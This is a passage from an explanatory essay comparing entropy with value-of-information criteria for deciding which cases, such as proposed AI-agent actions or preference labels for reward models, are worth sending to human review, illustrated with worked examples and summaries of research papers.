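For some decisions, log loss is the natural choice. Grünwald and Dawid mention data compression, where each possible message gets a code and the aim is to minimize the average code length. The ideal length of a code is the negative logarithm of the message's probability, so the shortest achievable average is essentially the entropy. They also mention gambling in which the gambler cares about the logarithm of their wealth.

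Deciding whether to allow or block a command is quite different from forecasting under log loss, where someone who gives zero probability to something that then happens suffers an infinite loss. Frankel and Kamenica note that no decision problem with only finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty, so the infinite loss is unavoidable.

Frankel and Kamenica also relate entropy to simple threshold decisions. When a question has two possible answers, adding up the value of perfect information for every threshold r between 0 and 1, weighted by 1/(r(1 − r)), gives entropy. Equal weights give the Brier uncertainty, up to a constant factor.

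This is a reasonable defence of entropy when nobody knows which threshold people will eventually use. Using entropy means giving a threshold near 2% about twelve times the weight of one near 40%, and the same weight as one near 98%. A company that knows its filters block commands at 2% and 40% can count only those two thresholds.

### Every sensible measure has a decision behind it

DeGroot's construction derives a measure of uncertainty from a loss. Frankel and Kamenica also state the converse, which they present as a restatement of a known result. A measure of uncertainty is the expected loss from not knowing the facts in some decision problem if and only if it is zero when the person is certain and is *concave*, which implies that no source of information raises it on average. To find a suitable decision problem for a given measure, one can let the action be announcing probabilities and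 choose a scoring rule that rewards honesty.

Margin, a common measure in uncertainty sampling, is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and a smaller gap counts as more uncertainty. With three classes, margin can't be the expected loss from uncertainty in any decision problem, because free information would then have a negative value. Suppose a model gives a command a 60% probability of being harmless, 20% of needing approval and 20% of being forbidden, so the margin is 40 points. An answer will rule out one of the two less likely classes, with an equal chance of either, and raise the other to 40%. The margin will shrink to 20 points whichever class is ruled out, so by this measure the answer is certain to make the model more uncertain.

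A measure that passes may still not suit a company's decision. Every concave measure that is zero at certainty corresponds to some decision, so the company still has to check whether that decision resembles its own.

Frankel and Kamenica's main results concern the value of a single piece of news after someone has received it. If the threshold is 50%, news that moves a probability from 49% to 90% changes the action and is worth 0.4 in their units, while news that moves it from 51% to 90% is worth nothing. No true distance between the beliefs before and after an answer corresponds to the value of news in any decision problem. The squared distance does, and it corresponds to Brier uncertainty in the same way that Kullback–Leibler divergence corresponds to entropy.

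### Choosing queries for a stated loss

*Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses DeGroot's idea to choose queries. Bayesian optimisation searches for the highest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the strength of a new material as its recipe varies. Each query is one experiment, and after the last one the researcher has to pick an action, such as which recipe to manufacture.

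The researcher states the possible final actions and the loss for each. The method then picks the query with the largest expected fall in h, which is the best choice if only one query remains. Neiswanger and colleagues prove that several established methods are special cases. With log loss on the location of the highest point, the method becomes *entropy search*. If the final action is to pick any recipe, and the loss is the negative of its strength, it becomes the *knowledge gradient*. If the researcher can only pick a recipe they have already tested, it becomes *expected improvement*.

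The choice of loss affects which experiments look worthwhile. Suppose two recipes are almost certainly the best and differ only trivially in strength. Entropy search may run experiments to find out which is stronger, because a forecaster would lose points for not knowing. The knowledge gradient gives those experiments almost no value, because the manufacturer would do about equally well with either recipe.

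The method also covers goals that the established methods don't. If a laboratory can manufacture k recipes at the end and keep the best, the loss depends only on the strongest of the k, so it helps to choose recipes that are unlikely to fail together. Neiswanger and colleagues report strong results on several such tasks, including finding a diverse set of high-scoring candidates. Their general algorithm requires a loss that varies smoothly with the action, so it doesn't apply to a choice between allowing and blocking. But with only two actions, one can calculate both expected losses directly.

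### When one source is better for everyone

People can sometimes agree on which source of information is better without agreeing on a loss. By David Blackwell's 1951 theorem, source A is at least as valuable as source B for every decision problem and every set of starting beliefs if and only if B is a *garbling* of A, meaning that someone could produce B's answers from A's answers alone, perhaps with added randomness.

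A summary written only from a transcript of an AI agent's work is a garbling of the transcript, so in principle the transcript is at least as useful for every decision, if reading takes no time or effort and the reader misses nothing. Two scans of a file are likewise at least as useful as one, because the reader can ignore the second.

One direction of the proof is easy. If B is a garbling of A, a person with A's answer can garble it themselves and act as they would have acted on B's answer, so they can do at least as well as with B. For the other direction, Liang considers a source B that is not a garbling of A. Some way of matching actions to facts is then possible with B but not with A, and one can always construct payoffs that reward it enough to make B more valuable.

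In many pairs of sources, neither is a garbling of the other. For example, a reviewer could answer either "Is the upload harmless?" or "Is it forbidden?" The model gives the upload a 50% probability of being harmless, so answering the first question would reduce entropy by 1 bit. It gives the upload a 25% probability of being forbidden, so answering the second would reduce entropy by only about 0.81 bits.

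Suppose, however, that the company only wants to block forbidden commands. Letting one run has a loss of 50, and blocking any other command has a loss of 1. Without an answer, it should block the upload, with an expected loss of 0.75. Asking whether the upload is forbidden removes all of this loss, so the question is worth 0.75. Asking whether it is harmless leaves an expected loss of 0.25, because half the time the answer will be no and the company will have to block the upload without knowing whether it is forbidden. That question is worth only 0.5, even though it reduces entropy more. A company that wanted to stop everything except harmless commands would instead prefer to ask whether the upload is harmless.

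When one source is a garbling of another, no concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy, ranks the garbled source as more informative. So the choice of loss can reverse a ranking only when neither source is a garbling of the other.

Blackwell's theorem compares information sources across all decisions, but decisions can also be compared by how valuable information is to them. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that every source is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first is equivalent to the second with a separate decision added. If a company uses the same label to improve both a strict filter and a lenient one, and its total loss is the sum of the two filters' losses, the label's value is the sum of its values for each filter, so it can be worth buying even if it only improves the strict one.

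## When the two criteria pick different cases

An AI agent proposes an action that is harmful with probability p, and the company running the agent can allow the action or block it. Allowing a harmful action causes a loss of L, blocking a harmless one causes a loss of c, and the other two outcomes cause no loss. Assume, generously, that the probabilities are calibrated and that a human reviewer is always right. Even in this simple decision, the two criteria can rank cases differently.

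### Three cases

Allowing the action has an expected loss of pL, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)c. The decision threshold is the probability at which these are equal:

p = c/(c + L)

The company should allow the action below the threshold and block it above. Medicine has a well-known version of this rule, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. A doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating are equally good.

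Giving the right decisions a loss of zero is less restrictive than it looks. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) points out that subtracting each action's payoff from the best payoff possible given the same facts produces the same two losses and the same threshold.

A perfect review always leads to the right decision, so it removes whatever loss the best unreviewed action would have had:

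VPI = min(pL, (1 − p)c)

In case A, an agent wants to reorder the columns of a shared spreadsheet. There is a 50% chance that someone will object, in which case undoing the change would cost $2. Leaving the columns alone when everyone wanted them moved would cost $1. In case B, the agent wants to update a shop's payment system. The update has a 2% chance of breaking the system, which would cost $10,000, and delaying a good update would cost $100. Case C is another update to the same system, with a 40% chance of breaking it.

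| | A: spreadsheet | B: safer update | C: riskier update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 50% | 2% | 40% |
| Decision threshold | 33% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss if allowed | $1 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Expected loss if blocked | $0.50 | $98 | $60 |
| Value of a perfect review | $0.50 | $98 | $60 |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.97 bits |

Suppose the reviewer has time for only one case. Ranking by entropy gives the order A, C, B, so the reviewer checks A, the spreadsheet, which is worth $0.50. Ranking by expected harm if allowed gives C, B, A, and reviewing C is worth $60. Ranking by value of information gives B, C, A, and reviewing B is worth $98.

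C is the most dangerous of the three updates, but it isn't the best one to review. A 40% chance of losing $10,000 is clearly worse than a $100 delay, so without a review the company should block C. A review helps only if the reviewer finds that the update is harmless and releases it. That has a 60% chance of happening and saves $100, so the review is worth $60. Without a review the company should also block B, but B is 98% likely to be harmless, so a reviewer would probably release it. In both cases the block already prevents the harm, and a review can only prevent an unnecessary delay. Both reviews would therefore be worth the same if a broken payment system cost $20,000 instead of $10,000.

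All this assumes that the company takes the best action when nobody reviews a case. If it instead lets every unreviewed case run, reviewing C lowers the expected loss by $4,000, reviewing B by $200 and reviewing A by $1, so ranking them by expected harm is then correct. But most of the gain comes from changing the default, as in the walnut example. For C, that change accounts for $3,940 of the $4,000.

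### Unequal stakes

A and C have almost the same entropy, but reviewing C is worth 120 times as much as reviewing A. Multiplying both losses by a thousand would multiply the value of a review by a thousand without changing the entropy.

The two possible mistakes in a single case can also cause unequal losses. An update with a 2% chance of breaking the payment system has the same entropy, 0.14 bits, as one with a 98% chance, but reviewing the first is worth $98 and reviewing the second is worth $2.

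High stakes don't guarantee a valuable review, though. A review is worth most at the threshold, and even there its value is only cL/(c + L), which is less than the smaller of the two losses. Suppose an agent wants to delete an archive permanently, with a 50% chance that someone still needs it. Losing a needed archive would cost $1 million, and keeping a useless one for another month would cost $1. Reviewing the deletion is worth 50 cents, the same as reviewing the spreadsheet, because the company can avoid the $1 million loss for at most $1 by keeping the archive.

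### Beliefs far from the threshold

A wide range of possibilities may lie entirely on one side of the threshold. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses the example of a health policy that is worth adopting if it is expected to prevent more than 500 strokes. Suppose it will prevent either 2,000 or 10,000, with equal probability. The variance is large, but the government should adopt the policy either way, so finding out which number is right has no value for this decision. If the two possibilities are 400 and 700, the variance is much smaller, but finding out could stop the government from adopting a policy that falls 100 strokes short. There is a 50% chance of this, so finding out is worth 50 strokes.

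In the allow-or-block model, a perfect review has zero value only when p is 0 or 1. An imperfect review, such as one that is right only 80% of the time, can have zero value even when p is well away from 0 and 1. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes patients whose probability of tuberculosis is so high that it would stay above the treatment threshold even after a negative test. The doctor should treat these patients without testing them, even though the diagnosis is still uncertain.

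Entropy ranks cases particularly badly when p is between the threshold and 50%. As p rises through this range, entropy increases, but the value of a review falls because blocking becomes more clearly right. For updates to the payment system, the range is 1% to 50%, and entropy ranks any two updates in it in the wrong order.

### Irreducible noise

Sometimes neither the model nor the reviewer can resolve the uncertainty. Suppose an agent must choose between sending a request to an outside server and waiting, and the server fails at random half the time. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, but nobody can predict it, so asking a person can't improve the choice.

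*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent learns by trial and error and can pay a language model for advice. In one situation, the rewards are very noisy, but every plausible model of the world recommends the same action. In another, the agent is at a familiar fork where small differences between the plausible models change which branch looks better. Total variance is higher in the noisy situation, but advice can improve the decision only at the fork.

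Suppose one button pays $0 or $100 at random and another always pays $10. The first button is better under every model, so advice has no value, although the variance of that button's payoff is 2,500. At the fork, the left branch pays $10, and the right branch pays $9 under half of the models and $12 under the rest, a variance of only 2.25. Without advice, the agent should go right, for an expected $10.50. Reliable advice would raise the expected payoff to $11, so it is worth 50 cents.

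Shihab and colleagues also tested a rule under which an agent asks for advice only when the estimated value of the advice outweighs the burden of asking. The agent had to reach objects in a simple grid world, and the adviser was a small language model that often gave bad advice. Over 60 attempts, an agent that never asked averaged a score of 0.093. Asking at every step took about 3,400 calls and lowered the score to 0.056, while asking when uncertain took 557 calls and gave 0.087. With the value-based rule, the agent made 75 calls and scored 0.122.

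The experiment gives no good evidence that the value-based rule chose better moments to ask. In further tests, spending the same number of calls on the earliest steps worked about as well, and on a second task the rule did no better than never asking. Its advantage over the uncertainty-based rule therefore seems to have come from asking rarely, on a task where a little advice helped.

But a reviewer can often resolve uncertainty that the model can't, by opening a file or phoning its owner to get information the model lacks, such as the location in the house-sale example from Heiss and colleagues. Noise that is irreducible for the model can therefore be a reason to ask a person.

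### Screening near the cut-off

*The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of noise in aid programmes. A programme can give a resource, such as a cash transfer, to a fixed share of the population. A model estimates each person's probability of being in need as accurately as the available data allow. Before deciding who receives the resource, the programme can also screen a limited number of people, for example by visiting their homes, to find out for certain whether they are in need.

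Without visits, the programme should help the people at highest risk until the resource runs out, which sets a cut-off. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues prove that the visits should go to a band of people around this cut-off. People above the band get the resource without a visit, people below it get neither, and people inside it get the resource if a visit confirms that they are in need. Visits to the people at highest risk would mostly confirm decisions already made, and visits to those at lowest risk would seldom find anyone to help.

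Suppose risk is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the population, and the programme can help 20% of people and visit 10%. The cut-off is a risk of 80%, and under the paper's formula the visits go to people with a risk between about 78% and 88%. With these visits, 96.6% of recipients would be in need, compared with 90% without any. If the visits went to the people with the highest entropy, whose risk is between 45% and 55%, 94.4% of recipients would be in need. Entropy therefore provides about two-thirds of the benefit in this example, even though it ignores the cut-off. It does this well because once a visit confirms that someone is in need, helping them is certain to be a good use of the resource.

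The best band extends above the cut-off by the share of the population that the visits will confirm as in need, and below it by the share that they will rule out. If risks near the cut-off are low, most of the band lies below it. Because the band isn't centred on the cut-off, a simple rule such as "check the cases nearest the cut-off" can miss some of the benefit.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested this with landmine data from Granada, Colombia, where about 10% of the map squares are contaminated. They assumed that clearance teams could treat 10% of the squares and survey 10% beforehand. Without surveys, 37% of the treated squares contained explosives. This rose to 57% with surveys just below the cut-off, 63% when they were centred on it and 70% with the best band. The theorem requires correct risk scores, but these came from a model trained on other municipalities, so the gain doesn't seem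 to depend on perfect estimates.

Total uncertainty still affects how useful screening is overall. In simulations where the programme could help 35% of people and screen 35%, screening added almost nothing when the model could already separate people in need from everyone else. When every person had a 50% risk of being in need, screening raised the share of recipients in need from 50% to 75%, even though the cases were identical and it made no difference who was screened.

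The paper also works out how to divide one budget between screening and helping. If a visit costs a tenth as much as the resource, and the budget is large enough, the programme should help everyone above a 90% risk without visiting them. The allow-or-block model gives the same rule when each review costs s. A review is worth its price when s is less than both pL and (1 − p)c, that is, when p is between s/L and 1 − s/c. At $10 per review, an update to the payment system is worth reviewing if its chance of breaking the system is between 0.1% and 90%. The spreadsheet is never worth reviewing at that price.

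### One answer that settles many later cases

The spreadsheet might still deserve attention if the same question keeps coming up. Suppose the company's agents will face the choice of whether to reorder columns 200 times this year, and one answer about the company's preferred layout settles every case. That answer is worth 200 × $0.50 = $100, slightly more than reviewing update B, which settles only that update. The entropy of the layout question is 1 bit whether it comes up once or 200 times.

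Health economists routinely make this adjustment. *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure* multiplies the value of perfect information per patient by the number of patients a recommendation would cover over five years. The estimates for the Netherlands rise from 53,140 eligible patients in 2020 to 61,019 in 2024, with later years discounted by 4% a year. Information worth €1 per patient would therefore be worth more than €250,000 in total.

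Shihab and colleagues give a formula for an agent that may receive unusable advice. Suppose a query succeeds with probability η, and the agent can reuse the answer m times. Each time, it replaces an action that falls short of the best one by g with an action that falls short by at most ε. The query is then worth at least

ηm(g − ε) − price

This assumes that the agent's action doesn't affect how often the same situation recurs, and that a failed query does no harm beyond its price. If the layout answer is certain to work, and the agents would otherwise lose 50 cents each time, the formula gives 1 × 200 × $0.50 = $100, minus the price of asking.

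### When the rankings agree

Entropy and the value of information rank cases identically if both kinds of mistake cause the same loss k in every case and each answer affects only its own case. The value of a perfect review is then k × min(p, 1 − p), which is k times the least-confidence score. With two possible answers, entropy ranks cases in the same order as that score.

The two criteria can also agree when the losses are unequal, provided that L and c are the same for every case and every p is below both the threshold and 50%. Entropy, expected harm and the value of information then all rise with p, so they rank the cases in the same order. This may describe a lot of routine monitoring, where the actions are similar and nearly all of them are safe enough to allow.

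*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) relies on such agreement between the two criteria to decide when an agent should request a critique of its next step. The paper estimates the gain from a critique by multiplying the probability that the agent is wrong, the chance that the critique corrects it, and the average improvement from a correction. It then uses entropy and margin as stand-ins for the value of information, because both are related to the probability of being wrong. This shortcut is sensible if mistakes are about equally bad and equally easy to correct, but it would work poorly for an agent whose mistakes range from a badly named file to a deleted database.

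### How entropy limits the value of information

Entropy also sets an upper limit on the value of perfect information, as long as it is the entropy of the right thing. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove this in an appendix to a paper on how analysts mislead themselves by looking at their data before choosing which result to report. Let X\* be the action that is truly best given the facts, and H(X\*) the entropy of the decision-maker's beliefs about which action that is. Then:

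VPI ≤ σ√(2H(X\*))

The entropy here is in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. σ bounds how widely each action's payoff varies around its average, in the sense that each payoff must be *σ-sub-Gaussian*. Roughly, this means that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a payoff always stays within some range, σ can be half the width of that range.

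The proof compares two people. One knows the facts and always takes the best action, X\*. The other doesn't know them, but could pick an action at random, choosing each with the probability that it is best. The second person's best choice does at least as well on average as picking at random this way. The value of perfect information is therefore at most the average amount by which the payoff of X\* exceeds that same action's average payoff. Russo and Zou's main theorem bounds this excess in terms of the amount of information X\* carries about the facts. Since the facts determine X\*, that amount is H(X\*).

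In the allow-or-block model, the best choice is to block the action if it is harmful and allow it otherwise, so H(X\*) is the entropy in the table. With σ set to half of L, the limits are about $1.18 for A, $2,200 for B and $5,800 for C. The true values are $0.50, $98 and $60, so the limit is very loose for the two updates, B and C, and wrongly ranks C above B.

The limit is most useful when there is little doubt about the best action. Suppose a command could be any of sixteen kinds of harmless maintenance, all equally likely. The command's effect has 4 bits of entropy, but allowing it is best in every case, so H(X\*) is zero and a review has no value.

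The reverse doesn't hold, because the value of information can be very low even when an agent is very unsure which action is best. An agent may be evenly split between two file names in a project that could earn or lose thousands of dollars. H(X\*) is then 1 bit and σ is large, but if the better name saves someone only a few seconds of searching, learning which name is better is worth almost nothing.

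Low entropy isn't always a good reason to skip a case either. The limit depends on the square root of the entropy, so cutting the entropy to a hundredth only cuts the limit to a tenth. If σ is large enough, a case with very little entropy can still be worth more review than one where the model is completely undecided, which is why B is worth more review than A.

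## Choosing what people label to train a reward model

When a person compares two responses, the value of that label is how much it improves the policy that developers later train with the reward model. To calculate this value exactly, a developer would have to retrain the policy for each possible answer to each possible query, which is feasible only for tiny problems. Researchers have looked for rules that need less computation but still account for what the policy will do.

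### Accurate reward models and good policies

A reward model can be badly wrong without harming the policy, so the labels that most improve its accuracy aren't necessarily the best ones to collect. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes, and route A is truly worth 1 point more than route B. The robot still takes route A if the reward model overrates both routes by 10 points, but it takes route B if the reward model overrates that route alone by 2 points.

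Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. A policy's *return* is the total reward it collects on average. We can write it as f·r, which means multiplying the reward r of each situation by the policy's expected number of visits f to that situation, then adding up the results. Suppose π is the best policy for the true reward r, and π̂ is the best policy for the learned reward r̂. In simplified form, their result is:

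regret of π̂ = (f_π − f_π̂)·r ≤ (f_π − f_π̂)·(r − r̂)

To see why, split r into (r − r̂) and r̂. The part with r̂ is (f_π − f_π̂)·r̂, which can't be positive because no policy does better than π̂ under r̂. The other part is the reward model's error in each situation, weighted by how much more often one policy visits it than the other. Errors in situations that neither policy visits, or that both visit equally often, add nothing.

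In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) used a driving simulator to test how well errors in a learned reward predict bad driving. Their reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to the other car. They invented 40 users with different weights and made 200 guesses at each user's weights. For each guess, they recorded how wrong the weights were and how badly the resulting car drove by that user's standards. Bad driving in one traffic situation had a correlation of 0.92 with bad driving in others, while the error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28.

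### Information Directed Reward Learning

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, IDRL, built around this gap. Its opening example is a robot that collects food for a person. The robot doesn't know what the person likes, but it can ask for a rating of each of four foods. It can take only four steps through a small grid with walls, and only two routes could turn out to be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn all the rewards equally well would ask about all four foods.

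In larger problems nobody can list the sensible routes by hand, so IDRL has to find them. It keeps a Bayesian model of the reward, which gives a range of plausible reward functions instead of a single estimate. It draws one of these at random, trains a policy to maximise it, and repeats this several times. This technique, called *Thompson sampling*, produces a short list of candidate policies, each roughly the best for one of the sampled reward functions.

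IDRL then picks the pair of candidates whose difference in return has the highest entropy, and chooses the query with the highest expected information gain about that difference. After the person answers, it updates its probabilities for the possible rewards and looks for the next query. When the queries run out, it trains a policy on the average of the remaining plausible rewards.

In the food example, suppose the robot's beliefs about the four ratings are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 9 for the cherry, 9 for the pear, 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn. One route collects the cherry and the apple, and the other the cherry and the corn. The difference in return is the apple's rating minus the corn's, which has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. If the answers are exact, asking about the apple would cut this variance to 1, and asking about the corn would cut it to 4. Asking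 about the cherry or the pear would leave it at 5. The robot therefore asks about the apple first, while a rule based on total uncertainty would start with the cherry and the pear.

Lindner and colleagues give two reasons not to choose the query that is most informative about *which* policy is best. Tracking a probability for every possible policy is usually impossible. And if several policies have nearly the same return, it hardly matters which of them is best, just as it hardly matters which of two good file names an agent picks.

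### Better policies from twenty queries

The clearest results come from two tasks in which a simulated robot, a jointed swimmer in one and a four-legged "ant" in the other, has to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement, with a limit of 20 ratings per method. The table gives the regret of the final policy, so lower is better.

| How the queries were chosen | Swimmer-Corridor | Ant-Corridor |
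|---|---|---|
| Uniform (random) sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by how much they would reveal about the reward was no better than choosing them at random. The competing methods spread their queries over the whole corridor, including parts the robot would not reach soon. IDRL first chose clips near the starting position, then chose clips farther along as the policy learned to move.

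IDRL found better policies without modeling the reward more accurately overall. In the swimmer task, its reward model was not necessarily more accurate than the others. In three smaller test environments, its average error over all situations was usually larger. The inequality above allows this, because the extra errors fall where they don't affect the choice between good policies.

Two of those smaller environments show how other plausible rules go wrong. In one, the agent moves along a chain, and every action in the first half moves it right, so learning the rewards there can't improve its choices. In the other, the agent picks one of two paths and then moves back and forth along it at random. One path contains the single highest reward, but the other has the higher average. A rule that selects queries to find the highest reward, such as expected improvement, will tend to select ones that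 don't help the agent choose the better path.

Lindner and colleagues also compared IDRL with a rule that selects whichever question would change the current policy most. A large change needn't be an improvement, so this rule differs from choosing questions by the value of information. For example, an answer that switched the robot to an equally good route on the other side of town would change its behaviour completely but be worth nothing. IDRL found better policies than this rule in the grid tasks, where running both was computationally feasible.

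### Where it lost, and how much computing it took

Lindner and colleagues then built a version of IDRL for neural networks and tested it on eight standard robot-control tasks, using 1,400 simulated comparisons of clips per task. IDRL learned faster on average. It clearly won on a one-legged hopping task, roughly tied on a two-legged walking task, and did worse than random choice on a few others, including one with a running robot called HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah result is surprising because that was the only task on which they had tuned the method's settings.

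Some of the average gain may also have come from the extra clips that IDRL's candidate policies produce for people to compare, which the competing methods didn't have. When Lindner and colleagues removed these clips, IDRL usually did worse, though it did better on one task. They suspect that much of the variation depends on which clips are available to ask about.

IDRL needs much more computing than other methods because it keeps training candidate policies. In the corridor tasks it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. Training the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, and the resulting policies were still better than those of the other methods. With neural networks, IDRL took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20. The extra computing is worthwhile if an expert's time is scarce and computing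 is cheap, but not if anyone can answer the queries in a few seconds.

A more basic limitation is that IDRL learns only what matters in one environment. Its designers warn that it might not be the best way to learn a reward model for use elsewhere. If the food robot moves to a kitchen where it can reach the pear, it won't have learned how much the pear is worth. The designers suggest choosing queries that lead to good policies across a range of environments, but they didn't test this.

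### Why IDRL is not the value of information

IDRL is a compromise between the two criteria because it measures information, but only about a choice between policies. It can still select questions whose answers are very unlikely to change that choice.

Suppose the difference D between two routes' returns has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Without more information, the robot should take the route with the higher expected return. The value of learning D exactly is:

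VPI = s φ(μ/s) − |μ| Φ(−|μ|/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. In the food example, s² is 5. If the two routes look equally good (μ = 0), the value is about 0.89. If the apple route looks better by 5 points, the value falls to about 0.01, because the answer will almost certainly confirm the robot's choice. The entropy of D is the same in both cases, so once both routes are on its list, IDRL rates the question as equally informative in each.

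Thompson sampling provides some protection. With μ = 5, the corn route is best under only about 1.3% of the plausible reward functions, so it would seldom get onto a short list of candidates. IDRL therefore partly accounts for how likely a policy is to be best when building the list, but not when picking a pair from the list.

### Asking about the costliest confusion

Wilde and colleagues proposed a rule that uses regret directly. They suppose that the robot learns one set of weights when the user really has another, and calculate how much worse the robot's route would be. If the robot's route scores 12 by the user's standards, where lower is better, and the user's best route scores 10, the regret is 12/10 = 1.2. A regret of 1 would be perfect. For each pair of plausible weights, they add the regret in both directions and multiply the sum by the probabilities of the two sets of weights. The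 user then sees the two routes from the pair with the highest result and says which is better.

They compared maximum regret with a rule that maximises information about the weights, over ten queries. In the simple driving task, the information rule found more accurate weights, but the cars drove equally well. With more features to learn, maximum regret did better. By the eighth query, three-quarters of its runs produced driving very close to the best, while the information rule made little progress after the sixth. In a third task, a robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that the user liked or disliked. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five queries. After eight, the information rule was still choosing paths that were on average about 15% worse than the best one.

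The queries were also easier to answer. In the simple driving task, the simulated user picked the truly better route 94% of the time under maximum regret and 84% under the information rule. Maximum regret selects queries about serious mistakes, and two routes that differ a lot in quality are usually easy to tell apart. But the simulated users were programmed to make more mistakes when two routes were similar, so this result is partly built into the experiment. Real people may also struggle with comparisons for other reasons, such as not understanding what they are looking at.

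*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that maximum regret takes less computation than information gain in one respect, because it doesn't require working through each possible answer. But it does require finding the best route for every plausible set of weights, which is easy for a toy car and very hard for a language model. Its advantage may also not hold up reliably, since it did worse when Lindner and colleagues tested it than Wilde and colleagues had reported. Lindner and colleagues couldn't tell why, because the original code was not public and they had to measure regret as a difference instead of a ratio, as some of their rewards were negative.

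### Asking where the policy might fail badly

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), a robot watches a person demonstrate a task and forms a best guess at the reward behind the demonstration. It then considers many other reward functions that also fit the demonstration. For each starting situation, it calculates how much its current policy would lose under each of these functions and takes a high percentile of the losses, usually the 95th. This is the *value at risk*, a measure borrowed from finance, and the robot asks for help where it is highest.

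In one of the paper's examples, every path from the right-hand side of a grid crosses a blue cell. For the second question, a rule based on the entropy of the robot's actions picks a cell next to a blue one. The value-at-risk rule picks a cell next to a yellow one instead, because the robot can't avoid blue from that side and so gains nothing by learning how bad it is.

In tests on larger grids, value at risk reduced the policy's loss faster than the entropy rule. Brown and colleagues also tried a different kind of question, in which the robot shows a whole path and the person marks the good and bad parts. Here an information-gain method did better per question, but it took 866 seconds to choose one, while value at risk took about a hundredth of a second. A person waiting beside a robot for its next question will probably prefer value at risk.

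The robot can also use value at risk to decide when to stop asking. It stops once its value at risk is below a chosen limit in every situation, for example 5% of the best possible return. The information measures provide no such rule, because nobody can say whether an entropy of, for example, 0.3 bits is low enough to let a robot set the table.

However, a percentile can miss a large loss that is unlikely. Suppose that in one situation the policy would lose 40 under 10% of the plausible reward functions and nothing under the rest. In another, it would lose 100 under 4% and nothing under the rest. The expected loss is 4 in both, but the 95th percentile is 40 in the first and 0 in the second. A robot that used this rule would never ask about the second situation, although it could do more damage there. A higher percentile would catch this case but could still miss a rarer disaster.

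### Learning rewards for a different task

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f that scores how alike two reward functions are, for example by whether they rank a set of behaviours in the same order. The method looks for the query Q after which two reward functions R and R′, both drawn from the updated beliefs, will agree most on average:

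choose Q to maximise E_q E[f(R, R′) | q]

Here q is the person's answer. A question scores zero if it only separates reward functions that give the same ranking, because the designer has said that such differences don't matter. Ellis and colleagues show that ordinary information gain is a special case, with a particular choice of f. Similarly, in DeGroot's construction, entropy is the measure of uncertainty that corresponds to one particular loss.

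The designer could also set f to minus the regret from following one reward function's best policy when the other is true. The method would then come close to the value of information, except that it would assume a policy drawn at random from those that could plausibly be best, rather than the best policy given everything known.

This approach also addresses the warning about new environments, since f can compare reward functions on the task where people will use them. In one experiment, simulated users answered questions about one model of robot arm feeding a patient, and the reward was for a different arm. In another, the questions were about the quality of comments in an online veterinary advice forum, and the reward was for comments in a philosophy forum. In both experiments, the new method learned more useful rewards than information gain did. But the designer needs examples from the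 new task in advance, much as EPIG needs a target distribution. The text experiment also used a simple sum of features, such as reading difficulty and relevance, and simulated preferences instead of real people's judgements.

### Random choice and language models

All of these methods are much harder to use when the policy is a large language model. IDRL would need to train several candidate models and keep updating them. Most research on preference labels for language models therefore uses some measure of uncertainty instead, but one recent test suggests this may not be worth the effort.

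Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. At each step, the current model generated several responses to each prompt, a selection rule chose some pairs, and an AI judge decided which response in each pair was better. One rule chose pairs at random. The other first selected the prompts whose responses had the highest entropy, then chose the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

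The active rule did not consistently increase how often the judge preferred the trained model to the original. In the runs Oh and colleagues examined most closely, with one of the stronger judges, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, models trained under either rule beat the original about 50 to 60% of the time. They attribute this to the current model already producing varied and relevant responses, so that a random sample is informative enough. The active rule also made each cycle of choosing, labelling and training take 20.2 times as long.

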